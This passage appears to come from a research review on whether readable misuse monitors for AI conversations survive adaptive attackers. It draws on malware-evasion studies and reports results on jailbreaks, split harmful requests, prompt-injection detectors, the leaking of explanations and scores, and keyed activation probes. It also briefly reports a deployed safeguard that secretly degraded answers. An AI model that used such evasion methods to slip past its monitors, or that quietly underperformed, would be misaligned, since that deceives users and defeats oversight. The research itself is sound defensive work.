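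Experiments on Android malware also suggest that removing features can be enough to evade a detector. In *Quantifying the Impact of Adversarial Evasion Attacks*, Abaid, Kaafar and Jha (2017) attacked a copy of Drebin, a detector that computes a weighted sum of yes/no features. An attacker who knew the features but not the training data could reduce its catch rate from 100% to 0% by adding and removing features, and to below 30% by only removing them. Abaid and colleagues judged that attackers could disguise three of Drebin's six categories of features, but that removing features in the other three, such as the permissions an app requests, would break the app. They recommend using features that attackers cannot remove without breaking the app. Most of their attacks changed only the feature values given to the detector, but they also modified one real malicious app, which Drebin failed to detect.

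A detector can also be monotonic over time. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* proposes reading a program's activity log while the program runs, with a score that each new line can raise but never lower. GAVEL's rules for phishing and tax scams are also monotonic over time, because they use only AND and OR, and a concept still counts as present after it is detected. This guarantee doesn't cover the neural network that detects the concepts.

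Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, argue that defenders have little choice but to use monotonic designs. They consider it unworkable to collect only unchangeable features, because attackers can change almost every feature of a file at least partly. They think it is more realistic to look for features that attackers can push in only one direction. They also prove that any detector that resists a given set of changes is equivalent to a monotonic detector on suitably transformed features.

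A simplified version of the proof uses the detector's own verdict as the transformed feature, with 1 for malicious and 0 for harmless. If the detector is robust, no permitted change can turn a 1 into a 0, so attackers can only raise this feature, and a detector that reports it is monotonic. As the proof shows, the theorem guarantees only that a suitable feature exists, and that feature may be as hard to find or to read as the detector itself.

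Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 features by hand, including the number of sections in a program and whether someone had removed its signature. Many malware detectors use thousands. Combined with a monotonic classifier, the 40 features give a guarantee only against attackers who don't have the malware's source code, such as customers who rent the malware from its developers. This design is the closest of those considered here to a short list of known features with a proven guarantee.

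Other researchers guarantee resistance to any sufficiently small change. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) does this with randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to copies of an input and combines the detector's verdicts on them. Gimenez and colleagues object that malware authors have no reason to keep their changes small, because victims never look at the file's contents. In the 2026 test, the ordinary detector still caught 99.80% of automatically rewritten malware, and the smoothed one caught 99.86%. The smoothed detector had a clear advantage only after the researchers also added noise directly to the features.

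### Spreading the weight over many features

A defender can also accept that attackers will change features, but make them change many. An ordinary detector learns large weights for a few very informative features, so an attacker who knows the weights changes those features first. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* counters this in Drebin by capping the size of each weight during training, which forces the detector to rely on many features about equally.

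They tested this against an attacker who knew everything about the detector, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The ordinary version's catch rate fell to 60% after two feature changes, while the capped version's took 15 changes to fall that far. The capped version did only slightly worse than the ordinary one on unmodified malware. As in most of the experiments by Abaid and colleagues, the attacks changed feature values rather than real apps. Each extra change to a real app increases the risk of breaking it.

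A short list of features can't benefit much from spreading its weight evenly. Suppose a detector has d yes/no features and the sizes of its weights add up to 1. If all the weight is on one feature, a single change can lower the score by 1. If the weight is perfectly even, each change lowers the score by at most 1/d, so an attacker needs at least d/4 changes to lower it by 0.25.

| Features | Weight of each | Changes needed to lower the score by 0.25 |
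|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.333 | 1 |
| 12 | 0.083 | 3 |
| 40 | 0.025 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 250 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 2,500 |

Drebin had 10,000 features in these tests, but it gained far less than the last row might suggest. Any one app has only a small share of the features, so it probably exceeds the threshold by only a small share of the total weight. The comparison between rows still holds. Even the best possible spread of weight across twelve features leaves the attacker only three to change, and a single change to the input may alter more than one of them.

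The researchers describe this as a trade-off between security and sparsity. A sparse detector uses few features, so people can easily understand it, but attackers can evade it with a few changes. A secure detector needs many features, including redundant ones, which makes it long and hard to describe. Choosing the weights carefully can't remove this conflict, because no set of weights can do better than 1/d.

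Even 10,000 features were not enough against an attacker who changed many of them. After enough changes in the mimicry attack, the malicious apps' features were almost identical to those of harmless apps, and no choice of weights could separate them. The researchers concluded that defenders need features that are harder to manipulate. They had also tested a version of Drebin that used only features attackers couldn't remove, taken from the file in which an app declares its permissions and components. It caught significantly less malware than the full version, even when nobody was trying to evade it.

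## Whether harmful conversations have features that must stay

Tong and colleagues could identify conserved features in malware because they could test in a sandbox whether a change had stopped the harm. Most harmful conversations can't be tested this way, because any harm happens later and somewhere else. Pessimists about readable monitors expect conversations to be harder to police than files, because a request can take almost any form. Optimists reply that the attacker still has to obtain something harmful, and that a monitor can look for that instead of the wording. So far, the evidence best supports optimists where the model acts on someone's behalf and pessimists where it only supplies text.

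### Knowing whether the harm survived

No general procedure can decide whether two programs do the same thing, so Pierazzi and colleagues treat an altered program as equivalent to the original if both give the same results on every test in a chosen set. A computer can run such tests on malware thousands of times without supervision, which let EvadeML search for working evasions. The tests also limit what the attacker can change, because many changes fail them. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) likewise holds that the gap between feature space and problem space makes attacks much harder in domains like malware.

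Nobody has an equivalent set of tests for harmful help. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that "harmful" output has no formal definition, so researchers usually ask another language model to judge it. Many of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. Attackers can also fool the judges. A defense that works much like the judge can score almost perfectly in a test without stopping the attacks the judge misses.

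People who attack models to find their weaknesses also often struggled to decide whether an output was harmful, according to interviews in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026). A single reply could contain both harmful and harmless fragments. Jailbreaks are inputs that get a model to answer what it would normally refuse, and one practitioner said they "aren't always as harmful as they seem".

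This uncertainty affects both sides, though probably not equally. An attacker without expertise may not know whether the instructions they received would work, but an expert can often tell by reading them. Defenders still can't observe whether the harm stops, so they have to justify any list of conserved features for conversations mostly by argument, as Incer and colleagues did for Windows malware.

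### What rewording costs the attacker

A malicious file usually works or doesn't. A disguised request can succeed partly, if the model answers but gives a worse answer than it would have given to a plain request. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way to measure this loss without having to judge harmful text. They made models refuse questions in mathematics and biology that have known answers, then used jailbreaks to get past the refusals. If B is the model's original accuracy and J is its accuracy on the questions it answers after the jailbreak, then

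jailbreak tax = (B − J) / B.

If a jailbreak lowers a model's accuracy from 80% to 60%, the jailbreak tax is 25%, the relative drop in accuracy. Across eight kinds of jailbreak, the tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%. In 2025, defenders could therefore hope that some ways of disguising a harmful request would also make the model's answer worse.

That hope has weakened as models have improved. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions. Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while the much more capable Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. The strongest attack also got 92% to 100% of a small set of harmful biology requests past Anthropic's deployed classifiers, and it reduced accuracy by less than 5%. Versions of that attack that were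 better at evading the classifiers did not reduce accuracy further.

The tax still exists. Averaged over all the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning, compared with 12.0% on those that mainly needed recall. In a preliminary test on an agent task, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average. Disguising requests may therefore still reduce performance on long, difficult projects. But Zhu and colleagues expect future models to retain more of their abilities, and recommend against relying on the tax to argue that a model is safe.

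A result from the malware literature shows why this matters for a monitor that knows its features. Let x be the features of a harmful input, s the monitor's score and τ its threshold. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real evasion requires some permitted change δ to the features with

s(x + δ) < τ.

This condition becomes sufficient if the attacker also knows how to produce every permitted δ exactly. Attackers who alter files rarely can, because keeping the file working tends to disturb other features. Attackers can come much closer by choosing their words, at least when the features describe only their messages and the model understands the request however they phrase it. They have less control over features of the model's reply, which they influence but don't write, and changing the request may change the reply in ways they didn't want.

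### Where harm could leave a mark

We can use Wagner and Soto's overlap condition to examine each candidate feature by asking whether a conversation could achieve the attacker's goal without it. A good feature would also need to be rare in harmless conversations.

The wording of a harmful request doesn't have to stay, because harm depends on what the attacker learns or gets done and hardly ever on particular words. A monitor that matches meanings instead of strings only makes the attacker look further for an alternative.

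A stated purpose is no safer for a monitor to rely on. An attacker gains nothing from admitting a harmful aim, since the help is just as useful whether or not they state it. WildGuard missed nearly half of Karne's requests that left the aim unstated, even though nobody wrote them with the monitor in mind. An innocent stated purpose is also weak evidence, because the monitor usually can't check it. If the model refuses to help without an explanation, the attacker has to give one, but honest professionals give the same explanations.

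The content of the reply is a better candidate for a feature that must stay. If the harm consists of learning how to do something dangerous, the information has to reach the attacker. That information is the closest equivalent in a conversation to the exploit code in a malicious PDF. SpecGuard uses this idea by requiring every rule to include, as a condition, some real help in the reply.

But the reply has the same two weaknesses as the conserved features of PDF files. The attacker must be able to understand the information, but the monitor may not, just as malicious JavaScript could run from places that a detector didn't read. And the information may not distinguish harmful conversations from harmless ones. A nurse and a poisoner can need the same facts about a drug overdose. A monitor that looked for those facts would flag both, and since there are many more nurses, nearly all its flags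 would be wrong. The two people differ in what they mean to do, and the conversation may not show that.

When the model is an agent, its actions are even stronger candidates for features that must stay. If the attacker wants the agent to send stolen data to someone, the agent has to send it. The monitor can read the recipient and the contents from a record of the action, and a test can check automatically whether the data was sent, which restores part of what a sandbox provides. But harmless agents also send data, so a single action usually needs some context, such as what the user asked for or who owns the data, before it counts as a sign of misuse. An attacker may also be able to reach the same end through different actions, as Wagner and Soto found when they replaced an attack that pH had blocked.

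The last candidate is the pattern across one or more sessions. An attacker can divide a task so that no single reply contains the whole harmful answer. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues studied this in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (2025), using 50 difficult biology questions that safety-trained models refused and weaker models couldn't answer. GPT-5 answered about 1% of the questions when asked directly, but 48% of the smaller questions that an attacking model had divided them into. The smaller questions mostly resembled harmless ones, and detectors that read one message at a time were much worse at recognizing them than at recognizing jailbreaks.

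In that case the harm depends on a combination of requests, so a monitor needs to keep track of earlier ones. Brown and colleagues propose tracking each user's requests over time and blocking the user once the evidence is strong enough. Their early results were promising. Yu and Guo's trajectory features apply a similar idea within a single session. But an attacker can collect the pieces through several accounts, and a monitor can't combine evidence from requests it can't link. Brown and colleagues note that their defense needs a stable identifier for each user. The pattern is also less distinctive than it sounds, since students and researchers ask long series of related questions too.

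The reply and the actions are the only candidates the attacker can't simply leave out, and only the actions leave a record that a program can easily check. Anyone choosing a dozen features for a readable monitor would do well to take most of them from the model's side of the conversation.

### A test of judging the agent's actions

Pramod and colleagues at Oxford provide the most direct evidence on where a monitor should look. Their October 2026 benchmark contains roughly 6,200 transcripts. In 1,164 of them, a user splits up a harmful task, and the researchers mixed unrelated harmless requests into half of these. Another 583 are harmless counterparts. A further 2,828 come from AgentDojo, an existing test in which agents handle email, banking, travel bookings and workplace messages. All of these contain an injected instruction, which the agent obeys in 1,881 and ignores in 947. The remaining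 1,644 are copies of the split-request transcripts, cut short at various points, in which the agent refuses to continue.

The researchers wanted to know when a monitor raises its first flag as well as whether it does. They define a harm window that opens at message E, where the agent first commits to anything harmful, and closes at message X, where it carries out the attacker's goal. In the phishing example described earlier, the window runs from message 25 to message 68. If t is the position of the first flag, the aim is to maximize

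P(E ≤ t ≤ X | harmful)

while flagging at most 10% of harmless transcripts. A flag before the window interrupts an agent that has done nothing harmful yet. The median window was 10 messages long for split requests and only two for injections.

Of the 17 monitor configurations, 14 used general language models with different instructions, and three used guard models. The table gives results for four of the 14, all running on Google's open model Gemma 4. "Caught" means flagged at any point, with false positives at or below 10%.

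| What the monitor judges | Split: AUC | Split: caught | Split: caught in window | Injection: AUC | Injection: caught | Injection: caught in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's latest message, seen alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 | 82% | 62% |
| Intent of the whole conversation | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 | – | – |
| Agent's latest action, given the whole conversation | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 | 99.7% | 95% |
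| Agent's behavior, from extracted quotes | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 | 99.5% | 90% |

The dashes mark a monitor with no usable threshold. Even at its strictest setting, it flagged 63% of the transcripts in which the agent ignored the injected instruction.

That monitor failed on injections, with an AUC of 0.52, because recognizing a malicious instruction doesn't reveal whether the agent obeyed it. Every injection transcript contains such an instruction, including the ones that count as harmless, so a monitor that looks for malicious content finds it in both groups. The low score doesn't mean that monitors can't recognize injected instructions. The guard models weren't responsible for it either, since they scored 0.80 and 0.63 on injections.

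A cleaner comparison used two nearly identical sets of instructions. One asked the monitor for the probability that the requests were malicious. The other also showed it the agent's messages and asked about the agent's latest action. This change raised the AUC on injections from 0.51 to 0.85 with Gemma 4, and from 0.62 to 0.99 with another open model, Qwen3.6. On split requests, where the harm comes from the user, judging the requests worked at least as well as judging the action, but the difference was small.

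The monitors timed their flags poorly on split requests. The best one raised its first flag within the window in only half of the harmful transcripts, and that figure is inflated because the researchers chose the threshold using the test data. With thresholds fixed in advance, it fell to 38%, and the monitor that judged the latest action in context fell from 43% to 21%. Nearly all the badly timed flags were early. The researchers examined 21 of these and found that 18 fell on preparation, such as drafting a deceptive message. Their labels deliberately place preparation before the window, so many early flags were right about where the conversation was going.

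The refusals show a similar problem. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts with most models, always because of something before the refusal. The monitor that judged intent flagged 82% to 99% with nine of the ten models, and usually gave the refusal a suspicion score of at least 8 out of 10. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because the agent did no harm. Some would be useful to a company deciding whether to investigate an account, since the user was working toward something harmful. People who build a conversation monitor need to decide clearly whether it should detect harmful users or harm done.

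All these transcripts were fixed in advance. The researchers say that good results suggest a monitor will catch unintentional abuses, but are not evidence of its robustness to an intentional adversary. One Gemma model wrote every reply and every simulated result of an action, which may make the transcripts more uniform than real ones. All 17 monitors were language models, so the results indicate which part of a conversation contains the evidence, but not whether a short list of named features could measure it.

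Pramod and colleagues did try one small adaptive test. They gave a language model the monitor's reasons for flagging a transcript and up to five attempts to reword the text around the agent's actions without changing the actions themselves. The model evaded the intent monitor on 5 of 40 injection transcripts and 2 of 40 split-request transcripts. At the threshold that allows 10% false positives, it evaded the monitor that judged actions on none of the injection transcripts and one of the split-request transcripts.

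This test in effect holds the agent's actions fixed and lets the attacker change everything else. If attackers really can't change the actions, rewording gains them little. But a live attacker could look for different actions with the same result, which the test rules out. Pramod and colleagues contrast it with SLEIGHT-Bench, in which the agent itself was the adversary and chose its own actions. At a 1% false-positive rate, a strong language-model monitor missed 20 of the benchmark's 40 attacks in all ten tries. A user attacking through an agent probably falls between these extremes, with some influence over the actions but no direct control.

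### Injected instructions under adaptive attack

To do harm, an injected instruction has to make the agent do something the user didn't want, and an attacker can hardly remove this property. A detector that reads each sentence alone can't measure it, because it depends on how the instruction relates to the user's request.

Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, built a detector around this relation. Their detector, CAD, checks each sentence of a web page, email or other document before the agent reads it, and deletes the sentences it considers malicious. An existing language model, φ, turns text into a list of 1,024 numbers. If q is the user's request, d the document and d₋ⱼ the document without sentence j, the features of that sentence are

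φ(sentence j) and φ(q, d) − φ(q, d₋ⱼ).

The first list describes the sentence by itself. The second describes how much the sentence changes the meaning of everything around it, so an instruction that doesn't belong should stand out. A small neural network combines the 2,048 numbers into a score. CAD is small and adds almost nothing to an agent's running time, but it isn't interpretable, because nobody can read its features.

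The researchers compared attacks written in advance with adaptive ones. The adaptive attacker did not know the detector or its threshold, but could try an instruction on the defended agent, see what happened, and have a strong language model rewrite it, up to six times. The table shows how often the attacker succeeded on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, which has longer tasks and unfamiliar tools. It also shows how often the agent completed the user's task without an attack.

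| Defense | AgentDojo: fixed / adaptive attack | AgentDyn: fixed / adaptive attack | User tasks completed: AgentDojo / AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% / 52.5% | 50.0% / 35.1% | 65.8% / 46.7% |
| DataFilter (filters text) | 12.8% / 33.8% | 22.4% / 31.8% | 64.2% / 40.0% |
| PIGuard (filters text) | 0.0% / 26.7% | 4.2% / 17.8% | 44.5% / 20.0% |
| Progent (limits actions) | 7.9% / 7.8% | 10.3% / 8.2% | 62.0% / 6.7% |
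| DRIFT (limits actions) | 2.5% / 6.1% | 3.4% / 9.9% | 49.1% / 18.3% |
| CAD | 0.0% / 8.0% | 3.5% / 8.6% | 57.6% / 36.7% |

PIGuard shows most clearly why testing on fixed attacks isn't enough. It stopped every fixed attack on AgentDojo but let through more than a quarter of the adaptive ones. CAD's performance dropped much less. Progent, which restricts what the agent may do, barely changed, as one would expect if the attacker can reword an instruction but still needs the action. But an action the attacker needs can still be hard for a defender to judge. Progent's restrictions also stopped legitimate work, and on the longer tasks the agent completed only 6.7% of what users asked for.

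Context mattered in a similar way. When Liu and colleagues removed the surrounding text from CAD's features, the success rate of adaptive attacks on AgentDyn fell from 8.6% to 4.9%. But the agent completed only 16.7% of users' tasks because the detector deleted too many ordinary sentences.

The adaptive figures are not a worst case. Six rounds of rewriting don't always produce a stronger attack, since the adaptive attacks did worse than the fixed ones against an undefended agent. The attacker also lacked the detector's features and scores, which people attacking a published monitor would have.

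### What this adds to the PDF results

Liu and colleagues then retrained CAD against simulated evasions, in two ways. One changed only the numbers, moving each feature of a malicious sentence in whatever direction most confused the detector, by up to a quarter of the typical size of such features. The resulting numbers might not match any real sentence. The other used real text, for which a language model paraphrased each malicious instruction in several styles without consulting the detector. A setting α controlled how much weight the evasions had in training:

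total error = α × (error on evasions) + (1 − α) × (error on original data).

The table shows results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. Each pair gives the share of user tasks completed when there is no attack, followed by the success rate of adaptive attacks.

| α | Trained on changed numbers | Trained on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no retraining) | 57.6% / 8.0% | 57.6% / 8.0% |
| 0.005 | 57.7% / 6.6% | 57.1% / 6.6% |
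| 0.01 | 49.4% / 4.2% | 50.5% / 3.8% |
| 0.05 | 44.0% / 2.1% | 41.7% / 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 44.0% / 1.9% | 24.6% / 0.0% |

The two methods gave nearly the same trade-off, though paraphrases usually preserved slightly more useful work. Both made attacks succeed less often and made the agent less useful as α rose. On AgentDyn the gains were smaller. With α at 0.01, attacks succeeded 6% to 7% of the time instead of 8.6%, but the agent completed about 25% of tasks instead of 37%. Some of that loss may be variation between training runs, since even the lightest retraining, which should have changed very little, came with a similar drop.

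For PDF malware, Tong and colleagues found that a simulated attacker who changed only numbers was a fairly poor substitute for a real one until they held the conserved features fixed. Liu and colleagues fixed no features but did about as well as with real paraphrases. This is encouraging for defenders who monitor conversations, because they have no sandbox for finding conserved features. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that limiting the size of each change had a similar effect to fixing features. The simulated PDF attacker could delete the exploit, whereas a malicious sentence whose numbers have moved only a little probably still represents something malicious.

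Training on paraphrases also seems to have helped the detector against another kind of attack. CAD trained on text that a language model had reworded without feedback, and it became harder to evade even for an attacker who used feedback. By contrast, most PDF detectors trained on EvadeML's evasions remained vulnerable to MalGAN. This comparison is limited, though, because the two text attacks both reword sentences and so are more alike than EvadeML and MalGAN.

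Like the PDF detectors that held up after retraining, CAD has far more features than a person could follow. A monitor with a dozen named features would probably gain less from either kind of retraining, because it has few others left to use once an attacker has changed the important ones.

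## Whether hiding or explaining the monitor changes the outcome

A company with a readable monitor can decide separately whether to show the design to outside auditors, publish the feature list, tell users why they were flagged, or show a score to anyone who submits a conversation. A readable monitor makes all of these easy but requires none of them, so the danger depends mostly on which ones the company chooses. Exact scores help attackers a lot and honest users very little. If attackers could otherwise avoid most of the features on a short list, keeping the list secret probably gives some protection, but it disadvantages honest users. A small secret that the company can replace, like a cryptographic key, looks more promising, but the main test of this idea on language models supports it less strongly than the headline result suggests.

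### Showing auditors the design

Auditors have to see how a monitor works to find its faults. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave government testers in both countries its safeguard architecture, detailed content policies, a record of known weaknesses, models without safeguards, and live classifier scores. The testers found several ways past the classifiers, including universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses and restructured its safeguards to address another. The UK AI Security Institute confirms that OpenAI also gave it non-public tools and safeguard details.

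Attackers gain from an audit only if someone leaks what the auditors saw, but then they could gain a lot. Anthropic reports that the scores let the testers refine their attacks and the documents let them concentrate on likely weaknesses. Anthropic doesn't compare these testers with others who had less information, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

Outsiders can also check a list hidden from the public. Anthropic built a classifier from a government list of nuclear risk indicators, ran it on hundreds of synthetic prompts, and sent the results to the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which confirmed that the scores matched the expected labels. But Anthropic's work with the testers was voluntary, and their access can end. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the British institute did not get Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

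### Publishing the features

The PDF experiments give only limited evidence that secrecy achieves little, because neither tested a detector that kept both its features and its scores secret. EvadeML evaded PDFrate without using the feature list, but it received exact scores. Hiding a third of the features didn't stop Šrndić and Laskov, who still knew all the most important ones.

A field experiment in Kenya more directly measured the effect of publishing a rule. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, recruited 1,557 people and installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. The app then offered them money if a rule classified them as, for example, a high earner. The researchers varied how much people knew about the rule. Disclosure reduced the predictive performance of ordinary rules by 23% on average, and that of rules designed to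 anticipate gaming by about 8%.

To design those rules, the researchers first paid people to change specific habits and measured how much those habits changed. People could increase their outgoing messages more easily than their incoming ones, and the average length of their calls was easier to change than its variability. The new rules gave less weight to whatever was easy to change. Secrecy therefore helped in this experiment, but choosing better weights removed about two-thirds of the loss from giving it up.

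Determined attackers would probably exploit a published rule more thoroughly than the participants, who were ordinary phone users competing for small payments. An average loss of 8% is also a poor guide to how a misuse monitor would perform at a very low false-positive rate.

Secrecy can also hurt honest people, and even the organization that keeps the secret. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, consider a bank that decides on loans while applicants adjust their finances to look better. Let f be the bank's rule and g the applicants' best guess at it. If err(f, g) is the share of applicants the bank misjudges when it uses f and they respond to g, then

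price of opacity = err(f, g) − err(f, f).

Hiding the rule can cause the bank to make more mistakes than it would if it published the rule. A bank that expects gaming can set a higher bar, because it assumes that good applicants will adjust enough to clear it. If they have to guess where the bar is, some will fall just short. Applicants adjust only as much as they think they need to, so many end up close to the guessed bar, and a small error in the guess can change the outcome for many of them. Ghalme and colleagues prove that, in such cases, everyone whose outcome changes would have been approved under a published rule. In their experiments on loan data, secrecy could add many mistakes, and it could do the most harm to people with few social connections to learn from. Secrecy can also reduce the bank's mistakes.

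This only partly carries over to misuse, because a company wants attackers to guess wrong about its monitor. But misuse is rare, so nearly everyone who guesses wrong will be harmless, such as a security researcher trying to work out how to ask a permitted question.

A company can reduce this problem by publishing the areas it restricts and keeping its monitor's features secret. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* lists the areas in which classifiers block requests to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, including offensive cybersecurity and much of biology, but doesn't explain how the classifiers recognize those requests. Honest users can plan around the restrictions, and attackers learn little that they couldn't have guessed.

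### What scores and explanations reveal

An attacker who knows a monitor's twelve features and sees exact scores can work out its formula in about thirteen well-chosen attempts. An explanation can reveal it faster. One common kind, the gradient, shows how much the score would change if each feature changed slightly. For a weighted sum, the gradient is the list of weights, so a single explanation reveals them all.

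*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) tested how much gradients help someone copy an image classifier. The table shows how many queries it took to make a good copy.

| Model | Predictions only | With gradients | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single layer, handwritten digits | 784 | 1 | about 1,000-fold |
| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | 1,000 | 10 | 100-fold |
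| Small convolutional network, photographs | 10,000 | 100 | 100-fold |
| Two larger networks, photographs | – | – | about 10-fold |

Averaging the gradients over slightly altered copies of the image, which makes the explanation easier for people to read, gave almost no protection.

Gradients helped attackers most against the simplest models, which suggests that explanations weaken readable monitors the most. But attackers also have the least to discover about simple models, so the gradient of a twelve-feature monitor would save them only about twelve attempts. If a company already shows exact scores, explaining them adds little danger.

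Explanations matter more when attackers don't know the features. In Milli and colleagues' experiments, the inputs were pixels, which anyone can see. Someone talking to an AI model sees only the text and doesn't know which facts the monitor extracts from it. An explanation that names the features reveals them, and for PDFrate, knowing the features gave attackers most of the benefit of full knowledge.

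With the invented monitor from the first section, how much a reason reveals depends on its wording. "We flagged this conversation under our cybersecurity policy" reveals none of the features. Adding that the user asked for attack code, named a target and had one request refused reveals all three, though not their weights. The reason could also say that the conversation would not have been flagged without the named target. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation because it gives a change that would have reversed the verdict. It is the most useful kind of reason for both wrongly flagged users and attackers.

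*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. In one, researchers used counterfactuals to build a copy of a model that agreed with the original about 93% of the time after 1,000 queries. Others recovered linear classifiers, decision trees and random forests exactly, assuming the counterfactuals were exact or optimal. *AUTOLYCUS* (2023) describes an attack that used lists of important features to copy decision trees and logistic regressions, which people choose because they are readable. The attack needed fewer queries than earlier exact reconstruction methods, and 100 were enough for a close copy on one medical dataset.

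The studies don't always show how much of this success was due to the explanations. Oksuz and colleagues propose measuring

Δ = (success with explanations) − (success without them),

with the same attacker, background knowledge and number of queries on both sides. Many of the studies changed the method of attack as well.

Researchers have concluded that no type of explanation is unsafe in every setting and that no defense works in every setting. In one study, altering the explanations before release changed the attack's success rate by less than a percentage point. In another, defenses such as adding noise to the explanations reduced leaks about which records the model had trained on by 46.5% to 95%, with little loss of usefulness. Withholding explanations doesn't always work either, because an attacker can sometimes derive substitutes from the model's predictions. Some attacks use a stolen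 explanation to reconstruct private information about the person it concerned, so a company that stores reasons for its flags needs to protect those reasons.

Nearly all this evidence comes from tabular data and images, and very little from text. Most of it also concerns copying a model. An attacker can practice on a copied monitor, but still has to find a harmful conversation that passes.

### Giving flagged users a reason

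Research on social media gives companies some reason to explain their moderation decisions. Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (*Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, 2019) found that Reddit users who received an explanation for a removed post were more likely to consider the removal fair and to post again. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) cites evidence that explanations also lead people to follow the rules better afterward. EU law requires hosting services to give reasons when they restrict a user's content. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this requirement as a way to help users understand and challenge such decisions.

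In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that detected certain requests about developing advanced language models and made the answers less effective without telling the user. AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic apologized and made the safeguard visible.

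Anthropic's explanation for hiding its safeguards supports the view that secrecy has some security value. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) quotes the company's statement that "visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". Anthropic said hidden safeguards could be narrower, which let it release the model quickly with few false positives. It therefore expected visible safeguards to take longer to develop and to wrongly flag more users, but it published no measurements of either effect.

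According to Anthropic's documentation, when the classifiers now refuse a request, the developer receives a broad category, such as "cyber" or "bio", and a short explanation. Honest users can see which policy to look up, while attackers learn only a little more than they would from the refusal itself.

Attackers can still learn from a refusal that an attempt failed, and try again. Anthropic now charges for some requests that it blocks before the model produces any output, "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". As of September 2026, it did so only in the categories where its false-positive rates were lowest. The charge makes repeated probing more expensive without hiding anything, but users whom the classifiers wrongly block also pay it.

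### Randomizing what the detector sees

Kerckhoffs's principle suggests publishing the design and keeping only a replaceable key secret. Bruschi, Cavallaro and Lanzi proposed something similar for system-call monitors in *An Efficient Technique for Preventing Mimicry and Impossible Paths Execution Attacks*. They added a module to the operating system that made selected calls appear to repeat. The repeats had no effect on the program, but the detector learned them as part of normal behavior. An attacker who imitated the program's ordinary sequence would not know how many repeats to include, so the imitation would look abnormal.

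In a test on a web server, the module increased the time spent on system calls by 5.9%. The researchers measured only this slowdown and ran no attacks. They argued from the design that the module would stop ordinary mimicry, but acknowledged that Kruegel and colleagues' method of regaining control after each call might still work against it.

### A secret key inside the model

*Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to conversations and tested it against attackers. An ordinary probe looks for a direction in a model's activations that already distinguishes harmful responses from harmless ones, so anyone with similar data can train another probe and find roughly the same direction. Activation Watermarking instead picks a direction at random and trains the model to use it for this distinction.

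The secret key determines the random direction w. The company then trains the model a little further so that its activations point toward w when it gives a harmful response and away from w otherwise. The training also penalizes changes to the model's predictions, to keep its answers mostly the same.

To score a response of n tokens, the monitor compares the activations hₜ at each token t with the secret direction:

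cₜ = (hₜ · w) / (‖hₜ‖ ‖w‖).

This is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The score is a weighted average,

T = Σ aₜcₜ / Σ aₜ, where aₜ = t/n,

so later tokens count for more, because harmful responses tend to become more explicit as they go on. If a four-token response had similarities of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, its score would be 0.27, compared with a plain average of 0.2. The monitor flags the response if T exceeds a threshold set on harmless examples. As with other probes, scoring takes almost no extra computation.

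Aremu and colleagues assume that the attacker has unlimited computing power, can query the deployed model without limit, and knows the original model, the method and how the company draws its keys. The attacker doesn't know the key itself and never learns whether the monitor flagged anything. The company presumably also has to keep the retrained model's weights private, since training builds the secret direction into them.

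The researchers used an automated attack called AutoDAN, which repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that work best. The ordinary version of the attack ignored the monitor, while the adaptive version also had to evade a stand-in for the deployed monitor. The stand-in was a smaller guard model for the two guard models, a separately trained probe for the unkeyed probe, and a monitor with a different key for Activation Watermarking. The table shows the share of harmful responses that each deployed monitor missed at a 1% false-positive rate.

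| Monitor | What it reads | Ordinary attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard | Text | 88% | 79% |
| Unkeyed probe | Activations | 75% | 93% |
| Activation Watermarking | Activations | 68% | 37% |

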